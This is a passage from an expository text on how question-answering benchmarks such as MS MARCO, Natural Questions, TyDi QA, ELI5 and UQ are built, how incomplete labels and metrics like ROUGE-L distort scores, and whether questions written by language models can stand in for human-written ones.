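BoolQ's questions are also hard to answer from partial input. Always answering "yes" scored 62.2% on the development questions, and BERT scored only slightly higher with just the question (64.5%) or just the passage (66.7%). In 2019, the best system scored 80.4% with both. The human figure of 90% comes from 110 answers that Clark and colleagues checked themselves. About half of the 11 disagreements were debatable cases and the rest were annotator mistakes, so a few percent of BoolQ's answers are open to dispute.

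### Asking people what they do not know

A search log helps only if many people search in the language and the log's owner is willing to share the queries. Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) wanted information-seeking questions in 11 very different languages, including Bengali, Finnish, Swahili and Telugu, so they asked people to write them for *TyDi QA*.

Each question writer saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and had to ask a question that the snippet did not answer and whose answer they wanted to know. The question did not have to be about the article. For example, someone who read "Apple is a fruit..." might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. Annotators then took the top-ranked article from a Google search restricted to Wikipedia in the same language and marked a passage and a minimal answer, or reported that there was none.

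These questions are not from a log, and having to think of something to be curious about is not quite the same as already looking for it. The rules also discouraged questions about opinions. But like search users, the writers did not know the answer or how a text would word it, which makes high lexical overlap less likely. Not knowing these things also leads to vague questions such as "What is sugar made from?", which could be about the chemical elements or the plants.

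Translating English questions would have been cheaper, but the translations would have kept English word order and reflected the interests of English speakers. One Bengali writer asked about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that an English benchmark is unlikely to mention.

*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) objects that questions written before a passage is chosen are not even meant to cover most of what the passage says. The query "harnwick bridge reopening" concerns one sentence of the Harnwick passage, and a system could answer it without understanding the engineer's warning or the spending on the library, which an exam writer would probably have asked about. The paper accepts that these benchmarks are useful for building systems that answer common queries. People also often read web pages to find one fact.

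### Why so many questions have no answer

In TyDi QA, 46% to 82% of questions have no answer in the article, depending on the language. To find out why, Asai and Choi examined 450 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and, with the help of native speakers, 350 from TyDi QA in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu.

| Reason | Example from Natural Questions | Natural Questions | TyDi QA, range over five languages |
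|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that the page lacks | "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd" | 25% | 50–74% |
| Needs a longer explanation than any one paragraph gives | "what is the difference between a bernese mountain dog and a swiss mountain dog" | 20% | 0–11% |
| Needs facts from several places | "how many states in india have at least one international border" | 6% | 0–32% |
| Unclear or not really a question | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | 38% | 2–14% |
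| Rests on a false assumption | "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" | 3% | 0–6% |
| The annotator missed the answer | "who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day" | 8% | 1–18% |

In about half of the unanswerable Natural Questions cases, the question was reasonable and the problem was the choice of page or the rule that one paragraph must contain the answer. Asai and Choi found about three quarters of the missing answers on websites outside Wikipedia. In Bengali, Japanese and Korean, most were in a different Wikipedia article from the one the search had chosen. "Unanswerable" therefore usually describes the pairing of a question with a document, and a better search would change the label.

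Unlike unanswerable questions from a search log, those in SQuAD 2.0 were written by workers to look answerable, often by changing one detail. Asai and Choi compared how accurately systems could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones in each benchmark.

| Basis for the decision | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common label | 58.9% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
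| Question only | 72.7% | 70.2% | 63.0% |
| Question and text | 82.5% | 79.4% | 94.1% |

On SQuAD 2.0, the paragraph is nearly enough to determine whether a question can be answered, because the changed detail either fits the paragraph or does not. On the other two, the question alone reveals more about whether it can be answered, and the text reveals less. In Natural Questions, a system can often spot an unanswerable query by its form. Of 50 unanswerable queries that a system without the text identified correctly, about a third were vague or were not questions, and others asked for a list or for the best of something. Some contained phrases such as "which of the following", apparently because users had pasted homework or exam questions into the search box. A search log therefore also contains some probing questions.

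The text does not always settle whether a question from a search log has an answer, because a page may answer it only partly and people disagree about whether that is enough. Two annotators of Natural Questions agreed only 78.9% of the time on whether a question had an answer, less often than the system matched the reference. A page that looks relevant can also mislead a system. Asked who sang "Angel of My Life" and given a page about the song "My Life", one system answered Billy Joel with high confidence.

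Scoring by abstention also fails to reward the reply a user would want. No Harry Potter film came out in 2008, because the studio moved the sixth one to 2009. A helpful reply would explain this, but the benchmark counts only "no answer" as correct.

### From reading test to search test

In October 2018, Bajaj and colleagues released extra files for a different task. The system receives a query and 1,000 passages from a simple keyword search, and ranks the passages by how likely they are to answer the query. In another version, it searches the whole collection of 8.8 million passages. The correct results are the passages that the editors marked when they wrote their answers.

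The usual score is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages the scores of all queries. A query scores 1/r if its first correct passage is in position r, and 0 if no correct passage is in the top ten. A system that puts the correct passage first for one query, third for another and outside the top ten for a third scores (1 + 1/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.44.

Ranking passages by relevance became the main use of MS MARCO. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best score on the development queries rose from 0.165 in November 2018 to 0.426 in September 2020. In 2023, Lassance and Clinchant's *The tale of two MS MARCO* compared its role in search research to that of ImageNet, the picture collection behind much of the progress in image recognition. Its full name still includes "reading comprehension", but a high score on this task shows that a system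 can judge which passage is relevant, and the system never has to state the answer.

Researchers have also kept using the documents with new questions. In 2025, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, paired a cleaned-up version of a later MS MARCO collection with questions several sentences long. The task again required an answer, which systems wrote with sources after searching the collection.

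### Correct passages that nobody marked

The editors marked passages while writing answers, so an editor who had found one good passage had no reason to mark others. Editors also never saw the rest of the collection. Bajaj and colleagues acknowledged that unmarked passages probably contain answers too. Of the 6,980 queries in the usual development set, 94% have exactly one marked passage. A system that ranks a good but unmarked passage first loses at least half the points for that query.

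Arabzadeh and colleagues took a search system that had fallen to 30th place on the public ranking and found 5,112 queries for which its first result differed from the marked passage. Paid workers who saw both passages preferred the system's choice 58.6% of the time. A system with a perfect score would therefore have given users the less popular passage for most of these queries.

The workers' judgements were noisy. When the system's first result was the marked passage, they preferred it to the second result only 65.7% of the time. Some choices also have no right answer because the query is ambiguous. For "what is ladder move", the editor had marked a passage about climbing the career ladder, and the worker preferred one about an instruction in ladder logic, a way of programming industrial machines.

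To see whether better labels would change the ranking of systems, Arabzadeh and colleagues had workers compare the top passages of 12 systems for 500 queries and made each winner the new correct passage. Against these new labels, a system that always returned the editors' passages would have scored only 0.33, while the ten best systems in the study scored between 0.50 and 0.58. Those systems supplied the candidates, which favours them over the editors but cannot explain why their own order changed. Of the ten, the system ranked highest officially came seventh. Small differences between leading systems on MS MARCO are therefore poor evidence of which one searches better.

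In 2019 and 2020, TREC's organisers chose the opposite balance, running a search task on only 43 and 54 MS MARCO queries but judging an average of more than 200 passages per query. This makes the test much more reliable for each query, but it covers far fewer of the things people ask.

### The queries that disappeared

The search task leaves out queries without a marked passage because they can't be used for scoring. Gupta and MacAvaney (2022) calculated in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* that this removed 38% of the training queries and 45% of the development queries. Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain after a selection.

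Gupta and MacAvaney read 150 of the discarded queries and found only four badly formed. In another 20, the editor had overlooked a passage with the answer. For the rest, the ten passages Bing had given the editor did not fully answer the query. They then searched the whole MS MARCO collection for answers to 50 of these, using four different systems. Each system found an answer in its first ten results for between 56% and 68% of the queries, and only 15 queries had no answer in any system's first ten. Most of the discarded queries had an answer in the collection that Bing had not shown the editor.

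The benchmark lost 47% of the queries for a description or a number but only 28% of those for a place. The remaining queries are skewed towards questions that Bing could already answer in 2016 to 2018. This skew matters most for a benchmark valued mainly because its questions represent what people ask.

Gupta and MacAvaney could not label all the missing queries, so they estimated the effect on scores by making the selection stricter. If editors had looked only at Bing's first passage, 8,192 development queries would have remained instead of 55,542. The strongest of the four systems scored 0.332 on those queries, against 0.365 on the full set, and the other three also scored lower. The ranking did not change, but the systems' scores were far apart, so this is little evidence about how systems with similar scores would rank. Training on the stricter selection also made a system up to 9.9%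 worse on test queries with more complete labels.

Extrapolating the trend to the queries that Bing's first ten passages did not answer suggests that including them would change the published scores, but it does not reliably show by how much. The trend might not even continue in the same direction, since a query that one search engine cannot answer may be hard for others too.

### Two versions under one name

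A widely used benchmark can also change unintentionally. Lassance and Clinchant found that some researchers were using a copy of the collection in which the title of the web page had been added to 64.5% of the passages. For the query "what is project charter in project management", the correct passage explains project charters, and the altered copy adds the title "What Is a Project Charter?", which almost repeats the query.

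Passages with a title were more likely to be marked as correct, so having a title was itself a clue. Training and testing one search system on the altered copy raised its score from 33.8 to 35.3 out of 100. The same change made almost no difference on TREC's 2019 queries and lowered the score from 67.1 to 63.1 on the 2020 queries. Readers cannot compare a paper's score with others unless the paper states which copy it used.

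### Questions put to AI assistants

People now ask AI assistants many of their questions, and these conversations have become another source for benchmarks. For *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) selected 1,024 tasks from more than a million conversations with a chatbot. The users had agreed to share what they typed in return for free access.

In these requests, unlike in search queries, a user can explain the background, paste in a document and ask about it, or correct the assistant when it misunderstands. A person who pastes in a contract and asks whether the deposit is refundable has chosen both the passage and the question and does not know the answer. No method that starts from a search log produces this combination. However, many of the requests are for code, stories or advice and involve no reading of a text.

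Selection affects these benchmarks too. People who accept free access in exchange for their conversations may not be typical users, and they have reason to leave out private matters. Lin and colleagues also removed easy tasks, using language models to help judge difficulty, so the remaining tasks, like those in DROP and ReCoRD, are harder than what people ordinarily ask.

Most of these requests have no reference answer, so WildBench gives a language model a checklist for each task and has it grade a response or compare two responses. This removes the problem of the single marked passage, because any good answer can earn a high grade. But the result now depends on the grading model's judgement, which may be biased, for example toward a certain length or style. The person who asked the question still doesn't judge whether the answer was useful.

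## What does a question from a community forum test?

Like search users, people who post on a forum want an answer, but they are writing to other people. They can describe their situation, as the family moving to Harnwick did, and readers can ask for details, reply, and vote on the replies. *A survey of Community Question Answering* (2017) cites research showing that people use forums more for opinions and complex questions than for simple facts.

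Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) built the best-known benchmark of this kind, *ELI5*, from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations that a young child could follow. They compared its questions with those of other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Average question | Average answer | Questions asking "why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 42.2 words | 130.6 words | 44.8% |
| MS MARCO (2018 version) | 6.4 words | 13.8 words | 1.7% |
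| TriviaQA | 14 words | 2.0 words | 0.2% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 9.9 words | 3.2 words | 1.4% |

ELI5's questions are long because people often add a paragraph about what puzzles them or what they have assumed, and a good answer must take this into account. One person asks why Oreos soften when they go stale but bread hardens. The top answer explains that Oreos are drier than the air and take in moisture, while bread loses it, and suggests storing biscuits with a slice of bread.

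Few of ELI5's questions ask for advice or opinions, though. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) defines a long-form question as one that needs an objective explanation several sentences long, and excludes requests for personal advice, opinions and recommendations. The Harnwick post would not meet this definition. When a language model sorted ELI5's questions by the same definition, about 96% of those it was certain about qualified.

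### Documents found afterwards

A forum post comes without a passage. To turn ELI5 into a reading task, Fan and colleagues had to find documents for questions that people had already answered:

1. They kept questions with a score of at least two, meaning two more upvotes than downvotes, and at least one answer that also scored two or more. This left about 272,000 questions.
2. They took the answer with the highest score as the reference.
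3. They searched an archive of the web for the 100 most relevant pages for each question, leaving out Reddit.
4. They cut these pages, about 200,000 words per question, to an extract averaging 858 words. A program chose sentences that shared distinctive words with the question, along with the sentences on either side.

The people who wrote the answers never saw these extracts. They may have relied on memory, work experience or another website. Fan and colleagues checked 500 questions and found that the extract contained the full answer for 65% of them and something relevant for 92%. Even a perfect reader could not have fully answered about a third of the questions from the text supplied. When the extract does answer the question, the reference answer may still make different points.

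In 2019, Fan and colleagues trained one neural network to write answers from the question alone and another to write them from the question and the extract. The networks scored 22.7 and 22.8 out of 100, respectively, on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Either the networks of the time could not use the extract, or using it did not bring their answers closer to the reference.

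### Swapping the documents for random ones

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), Krishna, Roy and Iyyer tested this with a stronger system, which searched Wikipedia for seven relevant paragraphs and then wrote an answer. It ranked first for ELI5 on the public leaderboard of KILT, a suite of tests that rely on outside knowledge. When they replaced the paragraphs it had found with random ones from Wikipedia, its ROUGE-L score fell only from 24.42 to 24.20.

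Volunteers compared pairs of answers, one written with the relevant paragraphs and one with the random ones. At one setting of the system, they preferred the answer written with the relevant paragraphs 40% of the time and the other 33% of the time, and the rest were ties. At another setting, they slightly preferred the answers written with the random paragraphs, 37% to 31%. The leading system on a benchmark meant to combine searching, reading and writing was apparently not using the paragraphs it was given.

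Part of the reason may be that the system had been trained on versions of the same questions. For each of 300 questions in KILT's validation set, Krishna and colleagues found the seven most similar training questions and asked paid workers to compare them. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and all had a training question on a similar topic. Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by choosing test questions that shared few distinctive words with the training questions, but forum users can ask the same thing in very different words.

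This overlap doesn't fully explain the result. The system scored 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase in the training set and 24.8 on those without, although only 53 questions had no paraphrase and ROUGE-L may be too crude to show a difference. Krishna and colleagues also suggest that the reference answers share so few words with the retrieved paragraphs that training on those answers teaches a system to ignore the paragraphs. Removing duplicate questions would not solve that problem, which comes from adding documents after the answers exist.

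Other systems showed a similar pattern. BART, a language model from 2019, scored 20.6 on KILT's test questions without documents and 17.4 when a search component supplied documents. A high score on ELI5 is therefore evidence that a system can write an explanation in the forum's style, but very weak evidence that it can read. Current language models know far more than these systems did, so they need the documents even less.

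### Two ways to supply a passage

One way to avoid the problem is to pay people to write new answers from the documents, as He and colleagues did for DuReader, which pairs half of its search queries with pages from the forum Baidu Zhidao. Workers read up to five documents per question and summarised the answer in their own words, and experts corrected these summaries. The work took more than 51,000 hours, but each reference answer is based on text that the system also receives.

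DuReader also labels questions by type. "Is 39.5 degrees a high fever?" is a fact question, and "Does learning to play Go improve intelligence?" is an opinion question. Opinion questions make up 39.9% of the dataset, so people ask them on search engines too. Opinion questions often have several acceptable answers. For example, one reference answer to whether wisdom teeth have to come out is yes, because they are hard to clean, and another is that it depends on whether they cause trouble. In the forum half, 70.8% of questions have more than one answer, compared with 62.2% in the web half.

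The forum pages were easier for machines to use. In 2017, a neural reader had a ROUGE-L of 48.0 with forum documents and 31.2 with ordinary web pages, while people scored 60.7 and 54.4. Returning the paragraph that shared the most words with the question scored 38.3 on the forum half and 22.6 on the web half. He et al. conclude that web articles are harder for machines to comprehend. But a forum page already consists of a question and replies to it, so the people who replied have done much of the work of finding and phrasing an answer.

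Another solution is to use the forum's answers as the documents. *ColBERTv2* (Santhanam, Khattab and colleagues, 2021) does this in LoTTE, a search benchmark built on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects such as cooking, physics and Android phones. For each question, the system searches a collection of answer posts and gets a point if its first five results include an accepted or upvoted answer from the right page.

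LoTTE has two sets of questions for the same posts. The search questions are queries that Google answered with a Stack Exchange post, such as "is docx and dotx the same?" The forum questions are the titles of Stack Exchange posts, such as "How does the current know how much to flow, before having seen the resistor?" Santhanam and colleagues found that the search questions were brief and direct, and the forum questions were more open-ended.

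A standard keyword search succeeded on 48.3% of the search questions and 47.2% of the forum questions. Santhanam and colleagues' neural system, trained on MS MARCO, succeeded on 71.6% and 63.4%. Keyword search did almost equally well on both sets, but the neural system improved on it by 23.3 percentage points on the search questions and only 16.2 on the forum questions. The researchers suggest that this is because the search questions are more like MS MARCO's.

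LoTTE avoids the missing-passage problem, but it tests whether a system can find an answer, not whether it can write one. It also uses only post titles, so it leaves out the personal details that distinguish many forum questions from search queries.

### What votes measure

A forum has no examiner to check the answers, so benchmark makers usually rely on votes. This works fairly well in ELI5, since Fan and colleagues judged that 94.5% of 500 top-voted answers fully addressed the question. But 63% of the questions had at least one other answer that met the voting threshold, and the top-voted answer became the reference.

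Votes also depend on timing, because an early reply has longer to collect them. SHP-2, a large collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange replies, allows for this by counting one reply as better than another only if it was posted later and still scored higher. Jahan and colleagues combined comparisons from SHP-2 with two smaller sources, for a total of 1.3 million pairs of answers. They trained a simple statistical model on a sample of the pairs to predict from nine qualities which answer people preferred. Coherence and completeness had the largest weights, 0.59 and 0.41, while factual accuracy had only 0.05. Measurement error could partly explain the low weight, because software estimated each answer's accuracy, but voters may also be unable to tell whether a clear, thorough explanation is true.

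The asker may also want something different from what voters like. For example, a general account of Harnwick's ferry might win the most votes but not help a parent planning the school run. *CoPA* (2026) studies this difference on Stack Exchange and reports that giving a model a profile of the user brought its answers closer to that user's preferences.

### Scoring a long answer

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, ignoring any words in between, and computes F1 from its length. Suppose the reference answer to the Harnwick post is "The ferry stops in high wind, so plan on driving in winter", which has 12 words, and two systems reply:

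- "The ferry runs in high wind, so never plan on driving in winter" shares 11 words with the reference in order. It has 13 words, so its F1 is 2 × 11 / (12 + 13) = 0.88.
- "Count on using the car from November, because crossings get cancelled when it's gusty" has 14 words and shares only one in order, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (12 + 14) = 0.08.

The first reply gives the wrong advice but scores eleven times as high as the second, which is correct. He et al. noticed the same problem with "You can do it" and "You can't do it". For yes/no questions, they required systems to label each answer as yes, no or depends, and compared each answer only with reference answers that had the same label.

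Krishna and colleagues showed how little ROUGE-L says about ELI5 answers by scoring some that no reader would accept.

| Answer to the validation questions | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| A random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| RAG, a 2020 system that searches for documents | 16.1 |
| The question copied out five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, compared with the other human answers | 21.2 |
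| The system of Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 |

Repeating the question scored higher than a real system, and the researchers' own system scored higher than people. But when volunteers compared that system's answers with the longest human answers, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

The volunteer judges took about two minutes per pair, and many were computer science students who could not tell whether an answer about history or biology was correct. Researchers now often use a language model as the judge, as in WildBench, sometimes with a checklist called a rubric. For the Harnwick post, a rubric might check whether the reply includes when the ferry stops running and how long the drive takes.

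*ResearchQA* (2025) uses rubrics to score answers to its roughly 21,400 research questions because a long question has so many possible correct answers. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the *ResearchQA* score as the share of rubric items that an answer satisfies, with about 7.5 items per question. *DRBench Pro* (2026) scores whole research reports in a similar way, with 44,102 rubric items for 144 tasks. The scores depend on who chose the items. *ResearchQA* drew many of its items from experts' survey articles, while a program generated *DRBench Pro*'s items from Wikipedia. Neither benchmark uses forum questions, and a rubric for a request for personal advice would be harder to write.

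The judge can also be wrong. Jahan and colleagues found that three language models, including GPT-4o from 2024, agreed with people's preferences only 68% to 69% of the time; guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of its 419 disagreements with people. Some of the disagreement may come from noisy votes, and newer models may judge better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests judges on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens, while earlier tests typically used texts of fewer than 500.

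ELI5 itself is still in use. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses 10,444 ELI5 questions for training and 1,056 for testing.

### Questions that nobody on the forum answered

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *UQ* from questions that had never received a reply, so it has no reference answers. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites. Rules about age, views and votes, including a minimum age of two years, reduced these to 33,916. Language models then kept 7,685 that seemed difficult, clear and objective, and human reviewers chose the final 500. Requiring an objective answer excludes requests for opinions.

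UQ's questions come with no passage, so it does not test reading comprehension in the usual sense. Many of its mathematics questions need a proof, and a science fiction question may ask for the title of a book whose plot the asker only half remembers. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out or find an answer that the forum's users did not supply.

Nie and colleagues had no reference answers, so they had to judge each reply without them. In their main procedure, a language model works out what question the reply seems to answer and compares it with the real one, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the reply is correct and complete. They tested several versions of this procedure on an exam with known answers. Only 40% of the replies approved by the most precise version were correct, so people still have to check the replies that pass.

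In August 2025, the best model's replies passed the automatic checks on 15% of the questions. At least one model's reply passed on 144 questions. People checked 91 of these and accepted answers to 10. A common fault was citing references that do not exist. Much stronger models have appeared since these tests. Some of the questions may be obscure rather than hard, because a post can have hundreds of views without reaching anyone who knows the answer.

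## Do questions written by language models measure the same thing?

Exams, search logs and forums supply only questions that people have already asked. A language model can write questions about any text quickly and cheaply, and researchers increasingly use one in place of paid workers. Whether these questions can replace human-written ones depends on the benchmark's purpose. Measuring how well a system reads requires questions as hard as those a person would write, while choosing between two systems only requires questions that rank them correctly.

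### From passage to question

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A program cuts the documents into passages.
2. A model receives a passage with guidelines and writes one or more questions with answers.
3. Further model calls, and sometimes simple programs, check each question and reject the ones that break a rule.
4. People read a sample to estimate how many of the remaining questions are sound.

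Given the Harnwick passage and a request for questions about causes, a model might write "Why did the council put off repairing the footbridge after Ruth Dale's warning?" A program that deletes words can't target a skill this way. Like a hired worker, a model sees the passage, follows instructions and produces probing questions. Unlike a worker paid by the task, it has no incentive to reuse a pattern that is quick to write, and a researcher can revise the guidelines and see new questions at once. However, a model may add facts that the passage doesn't contain or give a wrong answer.

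What model-written questions measure depends heavily on how they are filtered. *MS-Exam-Gen* (Basit, Hanif and Shafique, 2026) describes a pipeline that produced 3,058 multiple-choice questions about the use of MRI scans in multiple sclerosis. Systems answer them without a passage, so the questions test knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the questions and also screened them against the source text, accepting 1,935 of 1,950 in one batch. Programs then applied stricter rules, for example that the correct option in a hard question could be at most four words longer than the distractors. Such checks flagged 1,217 of 1,293 hard questions from an earlier round as weak or as giving away the answer. The researchers replaced these, but no medical expert reviewed the new ones.

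Programming questions are easier to check than reading-comprehension questions because a computer can run the solution. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this check to write coding problems that were correct and harder than earlier ones. An answer about a passage has no equivalent test, so somebody has to check it by reading.

### Rebuilding CondaQA and DROP

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo, a 2024 model, to rebuild parts of two benchmarks whose questions paid workers had written about Wikipedia passages. DROP tests counting and arithmetic, and CondaQA tests what follows from a negated statement. For example, one CondaQA passage says that adult manatees lack incisors, canines and premolars, and a worker asked whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee.

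Each CondaQA question comes with the original passage and three edited versions of it. One expresses the negation in other words, one changes what is negated, and one removes the negation. A system that understands negation should answer correctly for all four passages. DROP's contrast sets include similar variants, some of which add a step to the question.

The researchers first gave GPT-4-Turbo the instructions written for the workers. After each revision of the prompt, one researcher read 16 questions and counted those that followed the original guidelines as valid.

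| Prompt | Valid CondaQA questions | Valid DROP questions |
|---|---|---|
| The workers' instructions | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| A new prompt, without filters | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| The best prompt, with filters | 81.2% | 100% |
| The best prompt on a larger sample | 72.8% of 114 | 88.7% of 115 |

In the later versions, the model wrote eight questions for each passage and the researchers kept the first that passed every filter. The CondaQA filters rejected questions that ignored the negation, asked for a fact the passage states, repeated the negation or had no valid answer. Adding a list of reasoning types to the prompt raised DROP's share from 43.8% to 75.0% but cut CondaQA's from 81.2% to 37.5%, so a prompt change that helps one benchmark may hurt another. The lower figures from the larger samples are more reliable, because the researchers had revised the prompts until a small sample looked good.

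The edits varied more in difficulty. On the larger samples, 98.2% of the edits that removed a negation were valid, compared with 88.6% of those that changed what the negation applied to and 65.0% of those that added a step to a DROP question.

### What the researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues then recruited 16 researchers and doctoral students in natural language processing. Each compared human-written and generated items in random order and chose the one that better met the benchmark's specification.

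The generated questions did slightly better. On CondaQA, annotators preferred the generated question in 35.5% of pairs and the human one in 32.3% (11 pairs against 10). On DROP, they preferred the generated question in 25.0% of pairs and the human one in 18.8%, and most of the other pairs were ties. They also judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58.1% of the human ones. But they preferred the human versions of DROP's added-step edits, by 34.4% to 18.8%.

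The generated questions had a much larger lead among pairs in which both the annotator and the researchers considered the generated question valid, at 53.3% to 20.0% on CondaQA and 31.8% to 4.5% on DROP. This count leaves out faulty generated questions but not faulty human-written ones, so it favours the model. The safest reading is that people who know the field saw little difference in quality.

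### Scores on the two versions

To compare difficulty, the researchers kept only valid generated items and paid 59 people to answer them. They dropped any item on which fewer than two of three people agreed. This left 59 CondaQA questions, 44 of them with all four passages, and 66 DROP questions. Each cell in the table gives the score on the human version, then the score on the generated version.

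| Model | CondaQA, original passage | CondaQA, all four passages right | DROP, token F1 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 |

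All five models scored higher on the generated questions, both on CondaQA's original passages and on DROP. The main exception to this pattern is Llama-3.3-70B, which did much worse on the generated version of CondaQA when it had to answer correctly for all four passages. Its score also fell from 67.3 to 57.1 on the passages edited to change what is negated.

On CondaQA, GPT-4o ranked last among the models on the human-written questions and first on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated questions can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

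The samples are too small to give that conclusion strong support. One question is worth about 1.7 points on the generated CondaQA set, and the top four models are within 4.4 points of each other. The models' ranking also depends on how the researchers ran the test. In the main setup, a model answered for all the related passages in one conversation. When the researchers used a separate conversation for each passage, Qwen rose from last to first on the generated questions, and Llama was no longer an exception on the four-passage measure (27.9 on the human version and 27.3 on the generated one). On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order on both versions.

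The size of the DROP gap is also uncertain. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. The human sample came from DROP's contrast sets and was unusually hard. Numerical answers made up 77% of the sample's answers, compared with 61.6% in the full test set, but the researchers rejected this as the explanation because the generated questions were easier even though 96.6% of them had numerical answers. The generated questions were clearly easier than the human questions in the sample, but perhaps hardly easier than DROP as a whole.

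### Why the generated questions were easier

One DROP passage describes an American football game that ends with a touchdown by Kevin Smith, "his second of the game". A worker asked, "How many more yards was the last touchdown than the first?" The reader has to find the lengths of the two touchdowns and subtract. The model generated a question about how many touchdowns Smith scored in total. The passage practically states the answer, although this looks like a counting question.

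The generated CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the workers' questions. Gill and colleagues think the workers interpreted the guidelines more loosely and added their own details. Judges who compare a question with the guidelines may rate it lower for this, but unexpected details can also make a question harder. The prompts may also have contributed to the difference. They split the writing into small steps with a check on each, which improved validity but perhaps made the questions more uniform.

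Another likely reason for the gap on DROP is that Gill and colleagues deliberately left out the original benchmark's filter, which rejected any question that BiDAF could answer. The change of writer may therefore explain only part of the gap.

A model might also find its own questions easy. Gill and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this, so they tested models from several families, but their results don't clearly show such an advantage. GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the questions, gained 3.0 points on CondaQA's original passages, while GPT-4o gained 14.3. On DROP, GPT-4-Turbo gained 22.5 points and Llama gained 24.1.

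The researchers acknowledge that they studied only two benchmarks and one generating model, that better prompts may exist, and that they did not compare how varied or representative the questions were. Making the generated questions harder would take many rounds of prompting, checking and testing, and checking is the expensive part. The researchers paid $1,744 for the 1,242 answers they collected for the comparison, or about $4.20 for three answers to one question, while DROP's makers paid about 62 cents to collect and check a question.

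### Choosing between systems

Generated questions are most common where no human-written benchmark exists. For example, a company may want an assistant that answers questions from its own documents using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the documents and passes the results to a language model. To choose between versions of the assistant, the company can have a model write test questions from the same documents.

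van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested this with about 100 human and 100 generated questions for each of four document collections. Two were public, SQuAD and the long-answer benchmark ASQA. The other two were a software company's product and sales documents, with questions that people had really put to its assistants. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions from a simple prompt, with no filtering.

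They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two benchmarks rank the systems identically and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. Four systems form six pairs, so if the benchmarks disagree on the order of one pair, τ is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

In the first experiment, the four systems differed only in how much text they retrieved. The average τ was 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU and 0.67 with ROUGE. In the second, the systems used different language models to write the answers, and τ was much lower and sometimes negative. The generated questions therefore ranked search settings fairly well but ranked models poorly. Ranking the search settings was also easier, because systems that retrieved more text usually did better on both kinds of question.

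Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the form of the questions and reference answers affects models more than it affects search settings, because models differ in style. They also suspect that questions written by GPT-4o favour GPT-4o, though they did not test this separately. Systems scored consistently higher on the generated questions, as in the study of CondaQA and DROP. One reason was that the best-matching piece of text was usually enough to answer a generated question, while human-written questions often needed more text.

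### Where the rankings agreed

The strongest support for generated questions comes from a search task. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 search systems on real Bing queries and on queries that two models had written from passages in the MS MARCO collection. The models were GPT-4 and T5, an older model trained on MS MARCO queries. The organisers first had GPT-4 rate each passage from 0 to 100 for whether it made sense on its own, and discarded those below 50.

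Human assessors then rejected queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. They kept 13 of 48 from T5, 18 of 49 from GPT-4 and 51 of 147 from Bing. The systems ranked similarly on the generated and real queries, with a τ of 0.85, meaning that about 92% of pairs of systems came in the same order.

GPT-4's queries averaged 10.7 words, almost twice the length of the real ones, and slightly inflated the scores of systems that used GPT models. The T5 queries showed almost no such bias, perhaps partly because the organisers had chosen them to match human queries in length and lexical overlap with the passage. The systems also differed widely in quality, which makes agreement more likely, and 31 generated queries are too few to separate nearly equal systems.

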